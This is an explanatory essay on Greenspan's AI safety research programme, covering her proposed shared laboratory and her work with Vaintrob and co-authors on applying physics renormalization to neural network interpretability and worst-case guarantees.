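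Ryan Kidd of MATS, who donated $25,000 to PIBBSS, gave a better defence of slow research than Greenspan did. He wrote that some of PIBBSS's research had a low chance of succeeding but might be critical if easier approaches to alignment failed. On that view, basic science is worth funding as insurance even if its results will probably come too late. This is a good argument for funding many small, risky projects, but it gives much less support to a new CERN.

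A second worry is security, since a shared laboratory would give many outsiders access to powerful models. Greenspan proposed tiers of access, with researchers applying to run particular experiments as they do at CERN. She accepted that vetting so many independent researchers would take a lot of work. The proposal seems sound for older and smaller models, and it would give outsiders more access than they have now. It is harder to defend for the newest models, because more capable models could do more damage if stolen or used maliciously. Companies also have the most reason to keep those models to themselves, and Greenspan offered little evidence for her hope that the benefits of collaboration would persuade them to share.

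The remaining objection is that much of this work would not be safety research. Greenspan replied that understanding a thing allows people to build and control it reliably, so a science of AI pursued in this way is safety science. This is her least convincing reply, because the same understanding can help people build more powerful systems. A few months earlier, she and her colleagues had themselves warned that basic scientists with a poor grasp of safety might accidentally advance AI's capabilities. She also suggested that the laboratory vet proposals for relevance to safety. That is more useful, although reviewers would often have to guess whether a discovery will help with control or mainly with capability.

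Greenspan has since suggested that AI safety should be open to many research programmes but strict about what they produce. That would at least give reviewers something to judge. She added that it is hard to set standards for each scientific culture that together make a good field.

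## Research with Dmitry Vaintrob and others on renormalization and neural networks

Greenspan had recommended starting with small collaborations on narrow problems, and her own AI safety research took that form. She studied whether renormalization could help people interpret neural networks, working mainly with Dmitry Vaintrob, who was a graduate student in mathematics at MIT in 2012, according to MIT ESP's *ESP Biography*. The two led the renormalization work at PIBBSS together, and Vaintrob wrote the background posts for their joint series.

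Greenspan wrote *Is AI Physical?* alone in January 2025 to introduce that series. She and Vaintrob followed it with *Renormalization Redux*. Her longer roadmap came out in March.

### A chain of magnets

Physicists use renormalization to work out how the description of a system changes with scale. Engineers can design a safe bridge without quantum mechanics, because atomic details affect the bridge only through a few quantities such as the stiffness of steel. Renormalization helps physicists find those quantities and justify ignoring the other atomic details.

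A row of tiny magnets, called spins, makes a simple illustration. Each spin s points up (+1) or down (−1) and interacts only with its two neighbours. The coupling K measures how strongly neighbours tend to line up despite the disturbance from heat. The probability of any arrangement is proportional to

exp[K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …)]

Suppose a physicist wants to describe only the odd-numbered spins. Spin 2 interacts only with spins 1 and 3, so she can add up the two cases, s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1, and remove it from the description. When K = 1, this leaves spins 1 and 3 about 3.8 times as likely to agree as to disagree. Doing the same for every even-numbered spin gives a new chain of exactly the same form, with a new coupling K′:

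tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

If K starts at 1, it becomes about 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. Neighbours agree 88 per cent of the time in the first chain, but only 56 per cent in the last. The last chain still accurately describes the spins that remain. Any two neighbours in it agree exactly as often as they did at the start, when seven other spins stood between them.

Removing detail in this way is called coarse-graining, and the resulting change in the coupling is called a "flow". This flow leads to K = 0, where the spins no longer affect one another. Physicists call this a fixed point because further steps change nothing. Quantities that shrink along the flow are "irrelevant", and those that grow are "relevant". Many different systems can flow to the same fixed point and so behave alike on large scales, which physicists call universality.

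The chain of spins is an unusually easy case. If a physicist removes spins from a two-dimensional grid in the same way, the remaining spins interact over long distances. Greenspan and colleagues note that the physicist can drop these long-range interactions by hand, but then the description is no longer exact.

### The case for physics

*Is AI Physical?* opens by comparing how machine learning researchers and physicists judge models. Machine learning researchers mostly look at how well a model performs on data, while physicists also want it to fit with everything else they know. Ptolemy's epicycles predict the motion of the planets as well as Kepler's laws do, but only Kepler's laws fit with Newton's later theory of gravity. Greenspan thought the study of AI lacked this test of fit with other knowledge. For example, researchers have found scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to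 its size, data and computing power, but they have a limited understanding of which ones hold generally.

She also valued physicists' comfort with rough estimates and their feel for when a detail matters. That fits Vaintrob's principle that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. Greenspan added that interpretability is partly subjective, because it depends on features that make sense to humans.

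Greenspan also warned that theoretical physicists tend to overvalue simplicity and to assume that everything follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which may not work for messy data from the web. Their intuitions might work in physics only because a large body of physics already supports them. She thought it dangerous for a young field to adopt one discipline's idea of good science too early, and suggested a more varied, "maybe even anarchistic" approach. She had studied how condensed matter physicists reacted to string theorists, so the worry is a natural one.

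*Renormalization Redux* is about quantum field theory, although Greenspan and Vaintrob weren't proposing anything quantum. They wanted the mathematics that physicists use for large numbers of interacting parts. A neural network has layers of simple units called neurons, and the number of neurons in a layer is the network's width. In a certain limit of infinite width, the neurons stop interacting, so physicists can treat them like non-interacting particles. For a network of realistic width, they add corrections, much as they do for weakly interacting particles.

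One of their main sources was *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book by Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin. In the book, the size of the corrections depends on the ratio of the network's depth to its width. Each layer in this picture gives a coarser description of the input than the one before. In an image classifier, for instance, detectors for curves combine into detectors for cats.

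In the infinite-width limit, a network's parameters hardly move from their starting values, so it can't learn new features, and learning features is much of what makes modern AI useful. In a reply to a reader, Vaintrob said that neither of them thought real AI systems were in this regime. He called it "a big accident" that Gaussian methods can learn MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Good results on MNIST are therefore weak evidence that the approach will work for language models.

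They hoped that a series of explanations, each finer than the one before, could describe most of what an AI system learns. A theory like those in physics would account for the difference between one explanation and the next, and the finest layer would be close to Gaussian. Vaintrob wrote that he was "more bullish" about this picture and that Greenspan was "more nuanced". They agreed that the Gaussian methods could at least fill gaps in other interpretability techniques. For example, when an explanation of a network leaves something out, researchers could model the remainder as Gaussian noise instead of only measuring its size. This takes little effort to try, but the important question for safety is whether the remainder really is noise.

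Vaintrob also borrowed an idea from the physics of metals. A physicist studying an impurity in a metal can treat the nearest few impurities individually and the distant ones as statistical noise. An interpretability researcher might likewise describe a few of a network's circuits in detail and treat the rest as background.

Two readers raised related problems. A field theorist asked what the "regulator" was, meaning the device, such as a maximum energy, that removes the part of a theory physicists don't trust. The authors suggested the depth-to-width ratio and a limit set by the data, but didn't yet know how the two fit together. Another reader argued that separating signal from noise requires first deciding what matters, and that the network's internals offer no principled way to decide. For example, a chatbot might go off on a tangent and come back, which changes its predictions of the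 next word but may not matter to anyone.

### The roadmap and its critics

The roadmap's central distinction is between implicit and explicit renormalization. Implicit renormalization happens inside a network, as it organises data into coarser structures during training or use. A researcher performs explicit renormalization afterwards to make the result understandable to people. The hope is that the researcher's simplifications will match the network's own.

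Image generators called diffusion models are probably the clearest example of the implicit kind. In training, noise gradually covers an image, hiding fine textures first and the overall composition last, and the network learns to reverse the process. The noise level is an obvious scale. Language models have several possible scales, since the topic of a text may stay the same for pages while the grammar changes from word to word, and nobody knows how to combine them into one.

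For the explicit kind, Greenspan started from sparse autoencoders, tools that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. With a bigger dictionary, a feature for "scientist" may split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, which looks like an increase in resolution. She compared these tools to the first version of renormalization, which physicists invented in the 1940s to remove infinite answers from their calculations and only later turned into a proper theory. The comparison is a little generous to sparse autoencoders, because physicists could check their repaired theory against experiments, whereas two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can produce different features, and no independent measurement shows which is right.

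Greenspan acknowledged several difficulties. In a metal it is obvious which atoms are neighbours, but in a neural network "near" could refer to adjacent words, similar meanings or similar patterns of activity. The scales in a network also don't differ by many orders of magnitude, as physical scales often do. She drew on philosophers of physics who argue that renormalization explains nothing without additional physical facts. For example, a magnet and a boiling liquid have the same mathematical description near their critical points, even though they are physically different. Researchers would have to discover what the additional facts are for AI. She was also unsure whether a concept like deception corresponds to anything in the way a network itself organises information.

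Her plan resembles the division between top-down and bottom-up models in her study of holography. High-energy physicists tend to start from a theory and follow it across scales, an approach she thought would suit implicit renormalization. Condensed matter physicists start from an observed phenomenon and remove whatever they don't need to explain it, which she thought would suit explicit renormalization.

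PIBBSS's *Call for Collaboration* offered researchers $5,000 to $10,000 a month and weekly meetings with Greenspan and Vaintrob, for projects lasting from a few months to a year. Applications closed on 27 April 2025. One of its two programmes was to build small test cases in which the correct description is known in advance and use them to compare different notions of scale. The other was to find features that explain networks better than those from sparse autoencoders. PIBBSS ruled out proposals that put progress in physics ahead of AI safety. Greenspan left safety guarantees and tests on large real-world systems for later.

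The first objection in the comments was that coarse-graining can't be undone. Many small-scale laws can produce the same large-scale behaviour, so a researcher can't work out the mechanism from the behaviour. In the chain of magnets, a final coupling of 0.11 could have come from K = 1 or from a chain with more complicated interactions. Greenspan agreed, but said she wanted to map the possible representations and how they relate to one another, not run the process backwards. A stronger reply is that a safety researcher may not need the mechanism if she can show that the missing details make no difference. Greenspan and her co-authors built their 2026 proposal around that idea.

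The same critic pointed out that attention heads can draw on any earlier word, so they mix information across all distances. Greenspan accepted that a theory of attention would not be local in the input, but said that long-range interactions "just change the flavor" of the method. That seems to understate the difficulty, because physicists often rely on locality to limit how much discarded details can affect large-scale behaviour. Without it, they need another way to set that limit.

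Greenspan had described learning as a flow towards more detail, but another commenter thought she had the direction backwards. A classifier reduces a detailed image to a single label, and it can handle new images because it discards irrelevant detail. Greenspan replied that both could be right, because a network may gain structure during training and discard detail each time someone uses it.

David Berman and Alexander Stapleton, who later became Greenspan's co-authors, had already found mathematical support for her view of training. In 2023, they and Marc Klinger showed that when a statistical model learns from data a little at a time, the equation for its changing parameters has the form of a renormalization flow in reverse, with more data corresponding to a finer scale. Still, the exchange shows how much the analogy leaves open. Until someone specifies the scale, "flow" can describe opposite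 processes, and it is hard to see what result would count against the analogy.

### A proposal for worst-case guarantees

In February 2026 Greenspan and eleven co-authors set out more precisely what they wanted. Vaintrob, Teixeira, Aryeh Brill, Jennifer Lin and Andrew Mack were at PrincInt with her. Berman and Stapleton were at Queen Mary University of London, Ro Jefferson at Utrecht, Artemy Kolchinsky at Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, and Anindita Maiti at the Perimeter Institute in Canada. Fernando Rosas was affiliated with Sussex, Imperial College London and Oxford.

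They called the approach scale-aware interpretability. A researcher starts with a set of features, a scale with a cutoff between fine and coarse, an acceptable level of error, and something to measure, such as a model's performance on a task or its score on a safety test. The method should then return a smaller set of features, rank them by how much they affect the measurement, and give an upper limit on the effect of everything it left out.

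This partly answers the reader who asked how anyone could tell signal from noise. The researcher decides what matters when she chooses what to measure. But she can choose badly, because a result about one safety test may not apply to behaviour that the test misses.

The limit on what is left out depends on a property called separation of scales. In symbols, let c stand for the coarse features, f and f′ for two versions of the fine details, and X for the measurement. Separation of scales means that

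|X(c, f) − X(c, f′)| ≤ ε

for every permitted change in the details, where ε is the acceptable error. If a researcher could establish this for a real model, she would know that nothing hidden in the discarded details could change X by more than ε. Sparse autoencoders offer no such assurance, since they may leave out features that matter.

The guarantee would cover only changes confined to the fine details. Any danger in the coarse features would remain, although the researcher would at least be able to see those features. The group also thought that a weaker, probabilistic guarantee was more achievable than a strict limit. Settling for the weaker guarantee could be a drawback for AI safety, where the worst outcomes may be very rare.

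The paper contains no new experiments and draws its evidence from a long review of earlier work. The most concrete example comes from Jessica Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Zohar Ringel, who studied Gaussian processes, the statistical models that very wide networks resemble. A Gaussian process breaks a problem into patterns, each with a number showing how strongly the model favours it. The model can't learn a pattern whose number is much smaller than the noise level divided by the number of data points. With a noise level of 1 and 1,000 data points, that ratio is 0.001, so the model could learn a pattern with the number 0.5 but not one with 0.00001.

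Howard and her co-authors removed the unlearnable patterns a few at a time, adjusting the noise level to compensate, and stopped at the first pattern the model could learn. On many real data sets, the method predicted how error falls with more data. Renormalization is useful here, and there is a clear reason for where to stop. But the method applies to an idealised model, and it predicts average error, which is quite different from a limit on the worst case.

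Other results in the review are smaller. Berman, Klinger and Stapleton's method ranks a model's parameters by how much information the data provides about them and discards the lowest-ranked, but they demonstrated it only on a toy network. A related method compressed MNIST digits into simple statistics involving at most three pixels at a time, and a classifier could still recognise the images it regenerated. These results are encouraging, but nothing in the review comes close to a guarantee for a large language model.

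For the next stage, Greenspan and colleagues took sparse autoencoders as their example of how a theory becomes a tool. In 2022, Anthropic used small artificial networks to study how a model can store more features than it has neurons. By the group's account, interpretability researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders within a year. The group similarly proposed a "toy model of renormalisation", in which researchers know the true hierarchy of features, and a general tool for finding such hierarchies in real models, but left both for future work.

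They acknowledged that the plan could fail if researchers chose the wrong scale, put the cutoff in the wrong place or misjudged which features matter. A feature might also be "dangerously irrelevant", a term from physics for something that shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour. This is the most worrying possibility for safety, because a rarely used mechanism that causes serious harm could look like a detail to discard. The group also warned that guarantees might weaken outside idealised cases and that the tool might cost too much to run on the largest models.

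### Early results and a second workshop

The February paper also listed several recent developments, most of them by its own authors. Brill released code for generating artificial data with a built-in hierarchy, which the toy model would need. Berman and Stapleton proposed a scale for language models based on how they divide text into pieces. Mack, Greenspan, Teixeira and two others wrote a paper, under review in February 2026, on sparse autoencoders that learn hierarchies of features.

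In 2025 Lin proposed finding features with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training a network on one example would change its output on another. According to a post on the blog *Fruit of Preterition*, patterns in this kernel can be read both as groups of inputs and as groups of the network's weights. This would help interpretability researchers see what a feature is about and which parts of the network produce it.

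Greenspan was also a contact for the group's second workshop on statistical physics and AI safety, a free five-day meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced in *Workshop · April 2026* (2026). The workshop included computer scientists and neuroscientists as well as physicists. In June, Safe AI Germany's *Physics-Informed Research for Ambitious AI Safety* advertised a talk by Brill on the same approach.

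By the April workshop, the agenda had a broader name, Physics Inspired Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability, and its organisers were promising a new roadmap. Teixeira introduced it in the keynote. According to *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, a summary of the week, the aim was now "high-confidence, statistical guarantees". That is more modest than the worst-case guarantees in the February paper's title, but closer to what the group had said it could reasonably achieve.
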